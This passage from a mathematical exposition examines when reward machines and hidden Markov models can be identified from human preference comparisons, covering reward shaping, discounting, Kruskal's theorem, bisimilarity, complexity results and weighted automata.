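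Checking whether two learned machines agree now requires pushing their rewards before minimising the machines and numbering their states. Otherwise, their tables could differ on nearly every line even though the machines predict exactly the same verdicts.

### The same formula as a training aid

Since the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers have also used the shifting formula to speed up learning. An agent that earns nothing until it finishes a long task learns slowly, so designers add small rewards for progress. Careless additions can lead the agent astray, for instance by rewarding it more for going round in circles than for finishing. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the environment states before and after the step, never changes which policies are best. They also showed that, apart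 from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition preserves the best policies in every environment. The function Φ is called a potential, and the method is called potential-based reward shaping.

Parac and colleagues define the potential on the states of a reward machine, with higher values closer to the goal, so the agent gets credit for each stage it completes. Their agent isn't sure which state the machine is in, because its sensors misread labels, so they average the potential over the possible states.

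So the change that designers regard as harmless for training is the same one that comparisons of closed runs can't detect. It still matters to someone who wants to interpret the machine, because two reward tables can fit the comparisons equally well even if one gives the first key a value of 1 and the other gives it 0.

People could also compare unfinished runs. For Markovian rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They explain that this set of comparisons is very flexible and even includes a single transition compared with an empty trajectory. With hidden memory, fragments from the middle of a run again begin in an unknown state, but comparing runs that start normally and stop early would be enough in principle to determine when reward is given.

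But people may not judge an unfinished run by its reward so far. Suppose two runs stop just outside the door, one with a key and one without. Neither has earned anything, yet many viewers would prefer the first because it is about to succeed. A judge who adds the prospects of the last state to the total so far is comparing shifted returns, G(x) + Φ(u), where G(x) is the total so far and u is the state in which x ends. The regret model of Knox and colleagues has this form in a deterministic environment, with Φ equal to the best total still available. If people judge this way and the learner assumes they judge by return, comparisons of unfinished runs produce a definite but wrong answer about when the reward is paid.

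### Clips of equal length

In many studies, people compare pairs of clips with the same number of steps. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on trajectory length to future work, so the derivation below is ours. We assume that the clips begin at the start of a run and that people judge them by return.

A clock with two memory states switches state on every label and gives a reward of 1 on even steps and 0 on odd steps. Its return for a trajectory of n labels is n/2, rounded down, so any two trajectories of equal length tie. They also tie under a memoryless machine that always gives a reward of 0, so comparing trajectories of equal length cannot distinguish the two machines.

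Shifting alone doesn't explain this, because a shift can't change the total reward around a loop. Two steps return the clock to its starting state and earn 1, while two steps of the other machine earn 0. The clock is a shifted version of a memoryless machine that gives a reward of ½ on every step, with Φ = 0 for the start state and Φ = −½ for the other. Equal-length comparisons can't reveal the ½ either, because they never reveal a constant reward per step.

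Comparing runs of different lengths can separate the three machines, but only for some choices of lengths. The clock gives four-step and six-step runs returns of 2 and 3, so comparing them rules out the machine that pays nothing. It doesn't rule out the machine that pays ½ per step, which gives the same returns as the clock whenever every run has an even length. Comparing a two-step run with a three-step run distinguishes the clock from the machine that pays ½ per step. The two runs tie under the clock, but at ½ per step the longer one wins with log-odds ½, or about 62% of the time, when β = 1.

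Equal-length comparisons can't reveal any reward that depends only on how much time has passed, such as a point that an impatient viewer takes off at every tenth step. They can reveal some other kinds of memory of time. If the door gives a reward only on even steps, "nothing, door" earns 1 and "door, nothing" earns 0, and no memoryless machine can account for the difference. Equal-length comparisons can also reveal memory of the key, since "left key, door" and "door, left key" both have two labels.

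For two histories x and y of the same length, the merging rule hardly changes. The runs xz and yz have equal length, so people can compare them directly, and the log-odds must be the same for every z. If x and y have different lengths, the learner can only check whether the log-odds between xz and xz′ match those between yz and yz′, for continuations z and z′ of equal length. This test is weaker because it can't detect whether G(xz) − G(yz) varies with the length of z. Histories that fail it need separate states, but passing it doesn't guarantee that they can share one.

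### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹. The invisible change now adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, and Skalse and colleagues show that this changes the total of an n-step trajectory by γⁿΦ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀). Setting Φ to 0 after "end" still removes the first term. In trajectories that never end, the case they mainly study, that term vanishes without this step because γⁿ tends to 0.

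The merging test needs a correction, because the same continuation counts for less after a longer history. Let |x| be the number of labels in x. Two histories are equivalent if

γ^(−|x|) G(xz) − γ^(−|y|) G(yz) is the same number for every closing z.

Using verdicts, one divides the log-odds of xz against xz′ by γ^|x| and the log-odds of yz against yz′ by γ^|y|, then compares the results. With γ = 0.9, passing through the door right after "left key" adds 0.9 to the return. After ten idle steps and then "left key", it adds only 0.31. Someone who forgot to divide would conclude that the agent's key had changed while it waited. Comparing histories of equal length avoids the problem, even if γ is unknown.

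Discounting also makes a delay look like a change of scale. The delayed machine for cans gives each reward one step late, so all its discounted returns are γ times those of the prompt machine. If β is known, comparisons can reveal this difference in scale. If it isn't, they may not, because when γ = 0.9, a prompt judge with β = 0.9 and a delayed judge with β = 1 give each verdict with the same probability. Whether or not β is known, comparisons can't reveal the extra state, since a one-state machine that gives 0.9 at each pickup has the same returns as the delayed one.

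Training an agent with discounting is risky when people judged the trajectories by plain totals. Take the machine from the first table with c = 1, which gives a reward of 1 for the first key and subtracts it at "end". With γ = 0.99, an agent that gets its key on the first step and ends the run 100 steps later gains 1 and loses only about 0.37, a net gain of about 0.63 without going near the door. The machine with c = 0 fits the same comparisons but gives no such gain.

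### A fixed horizon

If every run has exactly T steps, a history of three labels needs T − 3 more, while a history of five needs T − 5. No continuation can complete histories of different lengths, so no comparison can show whether they lead to the same memory state. The potential may also change from one step to the next. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers rewards from an agent's behaviour rather than from comparisons, also finds that with a finite horizon the potential can be different at each time step, and that it equals zero after the last one.

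A different limit applies when people can compare runs of any length up to T, including unfinished ones. In automata theory, a machine that only has to be right up to a maximum length is called a cover automaton. *On the Hopcroft's minimization algorithm* (2007) defines two histories as similar if they agree on all continuations that keep both within the limit. Longer histories leave room for fewer continuations, so they are easier to merge. Similarity is not an equivalence relation, because a history that has reached the limit is similar to everything.

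As a result, the smallest machine may not be unique even up to renaming. Suppose no trajectory in the building has more than two labels. Then "left key, door" shows that the key works once, but no trajectory is long enough to show whether it works again. Two different two-state machines fit every comparison, one in which keys last forever and one in which they snap after one use. No one-state machine fits, so both are smallest. Limiting trajectory length can also greatly reduce the number of states needed. If no trajectory has more than 50 labels, the ordinary two-state machine predicts every verdict of the person who starts to count passages double after the 50th label.

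### Noise of unknown scale or shape

As before, not knowing β does not change the merges, but it leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined. Comparisons of closed runs then identify the minimal machine up to renaming, shifting, the additive constant and one positive factor that multiplies every reward.

The test works with any strictly increasing function in place of the sigmoid. Ryan (2017), in *Uncertainty and binary stochastic choice*, describes a model that Gérard Debreu studied in 1958, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is such a function of the difference in their utilities. If returns are treated as utilities, two pairs of runs have equal choice probabilities exactly when their differences in return are equal. A learner can therefore check whether xz beats xz′ as often as yz beats yz′ without knowing the function. To find out how large the rewards are,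 the learner needs more information, such as the function's shape. A judge who never errs doesn't fit the model, because the choice probability then depends only on which return is larger.

We can also use the model to check the judge. If xz beats xz′ as often as yz beats yz′, then G(xz) − G(yz) = G(xz′) − G(yz′), so xz must also beat yz as often as xz′ beats yz′. If it doesn't, no return function fits the verdicts under this model, and the merges they suggest aren't reliable.

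A likely source of error is noise that depends on more than the difference in returns. For example, people may well judge long runs less consistently than short ones. Suppose β is 1 for short runs and ½ for long ones. A person would then prefer "door, end" to "end" about 73% of the time after a short history with a key, but about 62% of the time after a long one. The test would split "has key" into two memory states, although the person remembers the same thing in both. Comparing histories of similar length is again safer.

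## When the states of a hidden Markov model can be recovered

In every machine so far, the labels have determined the memory state, so anyone who knew the transition rule could work out the state from the labels. But some hidden states change at random. For example, a judge may be lenient for several clips and then become strict, with nothing in the data to explain the change.

A hidden Markov model describes this kind of memory. It has n hidden states and three sets of probabilities:

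- πᵢ, the probability of starting in state i;
- Qᵢⱼ, the probability of moving from state i to state j at each step;
- Eᵢ(y), the probability that state i produces the observation y.

The numbers Qᵢⱼ form the transition matrix, and Eᵢ is the emission distribution of state i. Each observation depends only on the current state, and each state only on the one before it. We also assume the chain is stationary, which means πᵢ is the probability of state i at every step.

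Suppose a judge watches a series of equally good clips and says yes or no to each. The judge says yes 90% of the time in a lenient mood and 40% of the time in a strict one, and the mood has a 20% chance of switching between clips. (Whether preference data supply several observations of one hidden sequence of moods is a separate question.) With enough answers, a learner can find the probability of every sequence of yeses and noes. Do these probabilities determine how often the judge says yes in each mood and how often the mood switches?

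Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied an early case of this problem. Their chain has four hidden states, two that always produce a 0 and two that always produce a 1. They showed that, under mild conditions, the probabilities of eight short sequences determine the probabilities of all sequences. But a four-state transition matrix has twelve free numbers, three in each row, so these eight probabilities can't determine it. Many different chains therefore give the same probabilities for every observed sequence, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

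The results are much more favourable for models with random emissions. Petrie showed in 1969 that almost all of them are identifiable up to renaming the hidden states. Later proofs are shorter and need only a few consecutive observations.

### Three observations around one hidden state

Take three observations in a row and consider the hidden state behind the middle one. If we knew that state, the first observation would tell us nothing more about the third, because the chain's future depends on its past only through the present. The three observations are therefore independent given the middle state, and their joint probability is

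P(a, b, c) = Σᵢ πᵢ Lᵢ(a) Eᵢ(b) Rᵢ(c).

Here Lᵢ(a) is the probability that the first observation is a, and Rᵢ(c) is the probability that the third is c, each given that the middle state is i. Both come from the emission distributions and the transition matrix. For example, Rᵢ(c) = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ Eⱼ(c), since the chain moves from i to some state j, which then produces c.

The probabilities P(a, b, c) form a three-way table, and the formula writes this table as a sum of n simple tables, each the product of three lists of numbers. If no other such sum exists, the table determines the lists.

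A two-way table usually has many splits, because the formula writes it as a product of two matrices and one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them. With three observations, this freedom can disappear. Joseph Kruskal proved the key theorem in the 1970s, and *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) applies it to several models, including hidden Markov models.

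A set of distributions is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, where weights may be negative. The Kruskal rank of a list of distributions is the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. Kruskal's condition is that the Kruskal ranks of the lists L, E and R add up to at least 2n + 2. When it holds, the table splits into n products in only one way, apart from the order of the terms, which corresponds to how the states are named.

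The rest of the argument takes three steps:

1. Suppose the emission distributions are linearly independent, so E has Kruskal rank n. Suppose also that the transition matrix has full rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Then the Rᵢ are linearly independent too, because an invertible matrix turns the Eⱼ into them. The same holds for the Lᵢ.
2. The three ranks add up to 3n, which is at least 2n + 2 whenever n is 2 or more. By Kruskal's theorem, the table determines every Lᵢ, Eᵢ and Rᵢ up to renaming.
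3. Each Rᵢ is a mixture of the Eⱼ with weights Qᵢⱼ. Since the Eⱼ are linearly independent, only one set of weights works, so the transition matrix follows.

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) proves that the distribution of three consecutive observations identifies the model, up to renaming the states, if the number of states is known, the transition matrix has full rank and the emission distributions are linearly independent. The emission distributions can otherwise have any shape. Gassiat and colleagues point out that dependence between observations helps. If the judge's mood were drawn independently for each clip, the answers would reveal only the average of their distributions under the two moods.

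### Two moods in numbers

The lenient and strict judge satisfies both conditions. Each mood is equally common in the long run, and the model gives these probabilities:

| First and third answers | Middle answer yes | Middle answer yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.338 | 0.445 |
| yes, no | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| no, yes | 0.122 | 0.205 |
| no, no | 0.068 | 0.145 |

A learner who has only this table can work backwards. Arrange each column as a two-by-two matrix, with the first answer choosing the row and the third choosing the column. Call the matrices A and S, and consider A − xS for some number x. By the formula for P(a, b, c), its entries are

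Σᵢ πᵢ (Eᵢ(yes) − x) Lᵢ(a) Rᵢ(c).

If x happens to equal the rate at which one of the moods says yes, the term for that mood vanishes. Only one product is left, and a matrix that is a single product has determinant zero. So the learner sets the determinant to zero,

(0.338 − 0.445x)(0.068 − 0.145x) − (0.122 − 0.205x)² = 0,

which simplifies to x² − 1.3x + 0.36 = 0. The solutions are 0.9 and 0.4, the judge's two rates.

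The judge says yes to 65% of clips overall. This is halfway between the yes rates in the two moods, 0.9 and 0.4, so the moods must be equally common. Switches in the two directions must then be equally likely, with some probability s. The probability of two yeses in a row is 0.338 + 0.122 = 0.46. Under the model, this probability is 0.485 − 0.125s, so s = 0.2. The learner has now recovered everything except which mood to call state 1.

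Pairs of consecutive answers would not have been enough. A second judge might say yes 85% of the time in one mood and 45% in the other, and switch moods once in 32 clips on average. Like the first judge, this one would say yes to 65% of clips and give two yeses in a row 46% of the time, so no table of pairs can distinguish them. The first and third answers in a triple are both yes 44.5% of the time for the first judge and 45.8% for the second, but it takes thousands of triples to detect such a small difference reliably.

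De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour (2015), in *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models*, give a method whose expected squared error in the transition matrix shrinks in proportion to (log N)/N, where N is the number of observations. A hundred times as many observations therefore makes the estimate somewhat less than ten times as accurate.

### Breaking the example

If the answer is yes 65% of the time in both moods, the answers are independent of each other whatever the transition matrix is. No sequence of answers can then show whether the mood switches after every clip or almost never. In the calculation above, S has determinant zero and every x satisfies the quadratic equation, so the equation no longer constrains x.

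When a hidden Markov model has more than two states, two states with the same output distribution may still affect the observations differently, because the outputs that follow them can have different probabilities. In the models of Blackwell and Koopmans, for example, the two states that produce a 0 differ in how likely the next output is to be another 0. The observations can then show that the next output depends on more than the last one, but they still don't determine the transition matrix.

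Distinct emission distributions are not enough to identify the model if each state is independent of the previous one. Suppose the judge's mood is lenient or strict with equal probability for each clip, regardless of the previous mood. The two rows of the transition matrix are then equal, so the matrix lacks full rank. The answers are again independent, with a 65% chance of yes, and moods with yes rates of 90% and 40% fit them as well as moods with rates of 80% and 50%. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) extends this counterexample to any larger number of states. In its construction, the chain always enters two particular states in the same ratio, and both states have the same outgoing transition probabilities, so their emission distributions can be mixed without changing the distribution of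 the observations.

A different problem arises if the judge has three moods, with rates of 90%, 60% and 30%. Each mood is distinct, but a yes/no answer has only two possible values, so the three distributions cannot be linearly independent. In this example, the 60% distribution is the average of the other two. The matrices A and S are still two by two, so the determinant gives at most two solutions, but there are three rates to find.

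Looking at longer stretches on either side of the middle answer fixes this. Two answers have four possible joint values, so using two before the middle answer and two after it makes the matrices four by four. Each side can then have three linearly independent distributions. This takes five observations in all.

Counting gives the same figure. A three-state model with yes/no answers has nine free numbers, six for the transitions and three for the emissions. A stretch of t yes/no answers from a stationary process supplies 2ᵗ⁻¹ independent probabilities, so three answers supply four, four supply eight and five supply sixteen. Five is the first length that could possibly be enough. (For two moods, there are four unknowns and three answers supply exactly four numbers.)

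Having fewer observed numbers than unknowns rules out recovering all the unknowns, but having enough doesn't guarantee recovery. Allman and colleagues recall an example by Leo Goodman in which people belong to one of three hidden classes and answer four yes/no questions. The model has 14 unknowns and the answers supply 15 numbers, but the distributions the model can produce depend on only 13 quantities, so the answers can't determine all 14 unknowns.

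Alexandrovich and colleagues proved that with longer stretches, the emission distributions only have to be distinct, not linearly independent. The transition matrix must still have full rank, and the chain must be ergodic, which means that it can get from any state to any other and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle. Then 2n + 1 consecutive observations identify a model with n states up to renaming, so seven answers are enough for three moods.

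The proof again groups the observations around a middle state. The hard part is to show that blocks of at least n − 1 observations on either side have linearly independent distributions, even when single observations don't. Kruskal's theorem requires the Kruskal ranks to sum to at least 2n + 2. Each block contributes n, so the middle observation has to contribute only 2, which it does if no two emission distributions are equal. With two more observations, the transition matrix can be recovered by comparing blocks of length n − 1 with blocks of length n.

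Only the true model has to meet these conditions. The theorem rules out a rival with the same number of states even if the rival's transition matrix lacks full rank or two of its emission distributions are identical. Alexandrovich and colleagues also show that the full distribution of observations determines the number of states, provided that all the candidates meet the conditions. Otherwise, one can always add a duplicate state without changing the distribution.

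Ergodicity excludes some natural kinds of memory. In the building with the key and the door, an agent that has a key never loses it. If the agent finds the key at a random time, one long run stays in "no key" until then and in "has key" forever after. A stationary version of this chain would never be in "no key". Recovering that state requires many runs, each observed from the beginning, and the theorems above don't guarantee recovery from such data.

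### Every model or almost every model

The theorems of Gassiat and colleagues and of Alexandrovich and colleagues establish strict identifiability, which means they cover every model that meets their conditions. Petrie's 1969 result establishes generic identifiability, which allows exceptions as long as they have measure zero. A model whose probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have zero chance of being an exception.

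The exceptions are rare because they satisfy polynomial equations. The probability of any sequence of observations is a polynomial in the model's entries, and a condition such as full rank means that some polynomial in those entries is not zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a thin set, like a curve in the plane.

Allowing exceptions shortens the stretch of observations. Allman and colleagues consider a model with n hidden states and m possible observations, and show that 2k + 1 consecutive observations generically identify it if

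C(k + m − 1, m − 1) ≥ n.

The left side is the binomial coefficient, which here counts the ways to distribute k observations among m values when order doesn't matter. For yes/no answers it equals k + 1, so the formula requires 2n − 1 observations, which agrees with the five we found for three moods. Far fewer observations are needed when each answer can take more values. If the judge gives one of five grades, three observations are generically enough for up to five hidden states, and five observations for up to fifteen. With yes/no answers, fifteen states would take 29.

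A guarantee for almost every model is less reassuring when someone designed the model, because designers often choose zeros, ones and equal entries, and polynomials tend to vanish at these values. All the models of Blackwell and Koopmans lie in the exceptional set, because their states produce each output with probability 0 or 1 and come in pairs with the same output probabilities. Allman and colleagues note a similar problem when a statistician fixes some of the unknowns in advance. The remaining models form a thin slice of the original set, and the whole slice might consist of exceptions, so generic identifiability has to be proved again for the slice.

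Randomness can therefore make a hidden state easier to recover. If four states produce 1 with four different probabilities, all strictly between 0 and 1, almost every choice of the entries is identifiable from seven observations. No number of observations is enough when each state's output is certain, as in the 1957 model.

### Bisimilarity and the smallest model

Reward machines were ambiguous in two harmless ways, since states could be renamed and states that behave alike could be merged. For hidden Markov models, the counterpart of merging is called bisimilarity. Two states may belong to the same group if they have the same emission distribution and the same total probability of moving into each group. Two models are bisimilar if they start in each of these groups with the same probability.

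Renaming a model's states always gives a bisimilar model, but bisimilar models can also differ in how they divide probability among duplicate states. Suppose the strict mood has two causes, tiredness and hunger, each with its own state, and the judge says yes 40% of the time in either state. From the lenient mood, the judge becomes tired with probability 0.15 and hungry with probability 0.05. From either strict state, the judge returns to the lenient mood with probability 0.2. This three-state model is bisimilar to the original model with two moods. It is also bisimilar to a model in which the judge becomes tired or hungry with probability 0.1 each, although no renaming turns one three-state model into the other.

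Partition refinement finds the groups as it did for reward machines, except that the first round compares the states' emission distributions and later rounds compare their total probabilities of moving into each group.

Merging in this way gave the smallest possible reward machine, but it may not give the smallest hidden Markov model. Suppose every run begins with the observation "key", followed by either "open" forever or "stuck" forever, with equal probability. In one model, half the keys are good and always open the door, while the others are bad and always get stuck. This model has four states: good key, bad key, open and stuck. In another model, all keys are the same and the lock jams half the time, so three states are enough. Both models give the observations the same probabilities, but partition refinement can't reduce the first to the second, because a good key and a bad key lead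 to different futures.

The difficulty is that a history now gives a probability for each state instead of a single state, and these probabilities may be different after every history. In the original example, after one yes the judge says yes to the next clip with probability 0.46/0.65, or about 70.8%. After two yeses the probability is 0.338/0.46, or about 73.5%, and it keeps rising with every further yes. The two hidden states therefore produce infinitely many classes of histories, each with different probabilities for later answers. The Myhill–Nerode construction, which turns each class into a state, would give a machine with infinitely many states.

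The smallest model has the fewest states whose mixtures reproduce the predictions after every history. Linear algebra quickly finds the smallest number of vectors whose weighted sums reproduce these predictions, but some of the resulting "probabilities" may be negative. For example, the predictions after four histories might form the corners of a square. Three points are enough to describe the plane that contains the square. But if every triangle that covers the square has a corner outside the region of valid probabilities, the model needs a fourth state.

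Zubia and Jansen (2026) recall in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* that Kiefer and Wachter proved in 2014 that minimising probabilistic automata is NP-hard. Like hidden Markov models, these automata have states that change randomly, but they read a sequence and accept it with some probability instead of producing one. By contrast, minimising a deterministic machine is fast.

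Checking whether two models differ only in the names of their states is also harder for hidden Markov models than for reward machines. We could number the states of a minimal reward machine in a standard way by following the labels from the start state, but an observation sequence doesn't determine the state of a hidden Markov model. Zubia and Jansen show that this check is as hard for hidden Markov models as deciding whether two networks have the same shape (the graph isomorphism problem). They know of no polynomial-time method for it.

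### Deciding whether a given model is identifiable

The theorems show that a model with distinct emissions and an ergodic chain of full rank is identifiable, but they may give no answer for a model that fails one of these conditions. Zubia and Jansen ask whether an algorithm can always decide whether a model is identifiable. Given a target model and a family of allowed alternatives with the same number of states, the algorithm has to determine whether some alternative produces the same observations without being the same model. "The same" can mean equal in every entry, equal up to renaming, or bisimilar.

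Checking whether the target differs from one other given model is fast. If two models with n and n′ states differ at all, they assign different probabilities to some sequence of at most n + n′ − 1 observations, the same limit as for two reward machines. There are exponentially many such sequences, but at most n + n′ of them need to be checked. After each sequence, the current weights of all the states form a vector with n + n′ entries, so at most n + n′ of these vectors are linearly independent. If the two models agree on a set of sequences whose vectors span all the others, they agree on every sequence.

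But identifiability involves infinitely many rivals, since their probabilities can be any real numbers from 0 to 1. Zubia and Jansen express the existence of a rival as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities of manageable size. Known algorithms can decide whether such a system has a solution using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, although they may take exponential time. Identifiability is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory, for all three meanings of "the same".

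It is also hard in the worst case. The proof turns a system of equations into a hidden Markov model, for instance

xy = ¼, x + y = 1.

A step of probability x followed by one of probability y has total probability xy, and when branches rejoin, their probabilities add. These products and sums allow the probabilities of certain observations to represent the equations. Zubia and Jansen add a switch z, which creates an artificial solution, x = y = z = 0, that gives the target model. A different model with the same observations exists exactly when the original equations have a solution. In this example, that solution is x = y = ½, with z = 1. An algorithm that could quickly decide identifiability could therefore quickly decide whether any such system of polynomial equations has a solution.

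This already happens in simple families, where every entry is a fixed number, an unknown or one minus an unknown, and the same unknown may appear in several places. If the unknown entries can all vary independently, except that probabilities must add up to one, the problem is still coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Both results hold for all three meanings of "the same", even with only two possible observations.

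The hard cases are models in which some of the entries are fixed or tied together. For a particular model, the easy checks are worth trying first, since computing the rank of a matrix and comparing emission distributions takes little time. If the model passes them, it is identifiable, up to renaming its states, among all models with the same number of states, and so also within any smaller family of those models that contains it.

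*Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) gives a test meant to settle every case in which the entries are free and the chain is ergodic, but the test can pass a model whose states can't be recovered. It lists the products Eᵢ(y)Qᵢⱼ for each state i and checks whether the n lists are linearly independent. Zubia and Jansen describe this criterion as sound and complete, but the judge who says yes 65% of the time in both moods is a counterexample. With a switching probability of 20%, the two lists are linearly independent, so the model passes, yet the judge's answers are tosses of a biased coin that reveal nothing about the switching. The proof wrongly relies on the joint probabilities of an observation and the next hidden state, which no observer has.

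## When memory changes at random and each comparison gives one verdict

The three-observation theorem needs several observations of one hidden path, which a comparison rarely provides. The judge watches two complete trajectories, each with its own hidden path, and gives one verdict. If the learner shows the same two label sequences again, the memory takes new random paths. Repeated verdicts on one pair therefore reveal only the probability that the first trajectory wins.

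Unlike someone who can only watch a hidden Markov model, the learner chooses the labels, so it can collect such a number for every pair of label sequences. What the learner can infer from these numbers depends on whether the judge responds to the average outcome or to what actually happened.

Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues introduced probabilistic reward machines in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (2021). *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) defines them as machines in which the current memory state and the label determine the probability of each possible next state. The reward still depends only on the current state and the label.

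### A judge who compares expected returns

Suppose the judge knows the probabilities of the memory changes but not which changes occur, like someone assessing a plan before it is carried out. Let Ḡ(w) be the expected return of the label sequence w. The judge prefers w to w′ with probability σ(β(Ḡ(w) − Ḡ(w′))), so the log-odds determine every expected return up to the usual additive constant.

To calculate an expected return, we only need to keep track of a row of numbers. Let p list the probabilities of the n memory states, and let g be the expected total so far. After the label a they become

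p′ = pT(a), g′ = g + p·r(a),

where T(a) is the matrix of transition probabilities for a, and r(a) lists the reward each state gives for a. Each step multiplies the row (p, g) by a fixed matrix that depends only on the label. Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2015), in *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization*, study this general kind of weighted automaton. It has a row of starting weights, a matrix for each label and a column of final weights, and multiplying them together gives a number for each sequence.

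The product doesn't change if we insert an invertible matrix Q and its inverse between each pair of adjacent factors. Multiplying the inserted matrices into the factors next to them gives a new automaton that has different entries but computes the same function. Balle and colleagues restate a classical theorem that if two weighted automata compute the same function and both have the smallest possible size, they differ only by such a change of coordinates.

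Renaming and reward shifting are both changes of coordinates. Renaming reorders the entries of p, and reward shifting replaces g with g + p·Φ, the expected total plus the average potential. A general change of coordinates can also mix the memory states, which creates an ambiguity that deterministic machines don't have.

### Flip or decay

Take two machines with a single label, "step".

- The flip machine starts in a state that pays 1. After each step it switches, with probability 0.1, between this state and one that pays 0.
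- The decay machine also starts in a state that pays 1. After each step in that state it moves, with probability 0.2, to a state that pays 0.5, where it stays for good.

The flip machine and the decay machine both have an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹ at step t, which gives 1, 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on. A judge who compares expected returns therefore gives the same verdicts with the same probabilities under both machines.

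Renaming states can't turn one machine into the other, because only the flip machine has a state with reward 0. Neither machine has states to merge, because its two states have different rewards. The change of coordinates treats the decay machine's second state as an even mixture of the two flip states. This mixture has an average reward of 0.5, and it stays even because flips are equally likely in both directions. Moving to it with probability 0.2 puts a probability of 0.1 on the state with reward 0 and returns the other 0.1 to the state with reward 1, which matches the flip machine. In the opposite direction, the state with reward 0 is twice the state with reward 0.5 minus the state with reward 1. The change-of-coordinates matrix can contain the resulting weight of −1 because its entries don't have to be probabilities.

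These two machines belong to an infinite family with the same expected rewards. The second state can give any reward c up to 0.5, provided the machine leaves the first state with probability 0.1/(1 − c) and returns to it with probability 0.2 − 0.1/(1 − c). The first state lasts 5 steps on average when c = 0.5, 10 when c = 0, and 20 when c = −1.

Every machine in the family gives each label sequence the same expected return, so the choice of machine doesn't affect decisions among known sequences, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the memory. If the reward represents a reader's interest in a long text, the flip machine describes attention that wanders and comes back, while the decay machine describes a reader who has permanently lost half their interest.

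### Counting dimensions instead of states

Although the states are ambiguous, the expected rewards do determine the smallest size of a weighted automaton that produces them. Arrange them in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, so that each entry is the value of the history followed by the continuation. This table is the Hankel matrix. For the flip and decay machines, it begins like this:

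| Steps already taken | next reward | one step later | two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.7048 |

The third row is 1.8 times the second minus 0.8 times the first, and the same rule gives every later row from the two before it. The first two rows are not multiples of each other, so the matrix has rank 2. A second theorem that Balle and colleagues restate is that this rank equals the smallest dimension of a weighted automaton for the function. (If the automaton has to add up the return as well, it needs one more coordinate for the running total.)

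The Myhill–Nerode construction counts distinct rows, because histories with the same future have identical rows. Here every row is different, so a machine with deterministic memory would need infinitely many states. Rank counts only the rows that are not weighted sums of others. As with hidden Markov models, the rank can still be smaller than the number of memory states in the smallest genuine machine, because the weights may be negative.

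Balle and colleagues also give a standard choice of coordinates, based on the singular value decomposition of the Hankel matrix. It exists if the absolute values of the function have a finite sum over all sequences, and it is unique up to signs if the singular values are all different. Like the numbering of a minimal reward machine's states, it allows two automata to be compared directly. But these coordinates are chosen for mathematical convenience, and there is no reason for them to match anything a judge remembers.

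### Random rewards are easier than random memory

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) introduces stochastic reward machines, in which the memory follows a fixed rule and only the rewards are random. In its example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and takes it to a market, where the price varies around 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum.

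Corazza and colleagues call two such machines equivalent in expectation if, for every label sequence, they have the same mean reward at every step. They prove that equivalent machines have the same optimal policy. Their learning algorithm converges to a machine equivalent in expectation to the true one if it knows a bound on the noise and the noise doesn't hide the difference between two unequal means. The algorithm learns from the reward of each step, not from comparisons. In their experiments, the earlier method of Xu and colleagues, which assumes exact rewards, inferred larger and larger machines to explain the noise until it ran out of time.

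A judge who compares expected returns gives the learner the same mean rewards without the noise, at least if people can compare unfinished runs. The Myhill–Nerode argument then works with these means in place of the rewards themselves. So if the learner knows that the memory is deterministic, it can recover the smallest machine up to renaming.

But expected returns can't show whether the memory is deterministic. In the building with the key and the door, suppose every passage with the right key is worth ½. Now suppose instead that half of all right keys are duds that never work, and that a passage is worth 1 with a working key and 0 with a dud. In this second case, the memory moves at random to "working key" or "dud". The mean reward of each passage is ½ in both cases, so comparing expected returns can't distinguish them.

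### Evidence from outside the comparisons

Sometimes the learner has other evidence about the hidden state. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study an environment whose hidden state produces a noisy observation at every step. One can use these observations to compute a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. In their model, the judge's verdict depends on the difference between two expected returns, each calculated with the correct beliefs.

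The observations come from one hidden path, so they carry the kind of information that the hidden-Markov theorems require. Zolnouri and Cayci first learn the hidden dynamics from these observations, then fit the rewards to the comparisons. They assume, but do not prove, that the dynamics are identifiable.

Their bound on the error in the learned rewards has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons, N, and shrinks like 1/√N. The second comes from errors in the beliefs, and the third from a correction that keeps the estimate stable. More comparisons don't directly reduce the last two parts, which are of order √ε, where ε is the average error in the beliefs. After roughly 1/ε comparisons, up to constants, improving the model of the dynamics should therefore help more than collecting more comparisons. The constants are large, however, since they can grow exponentially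 with the length of the trajectories.

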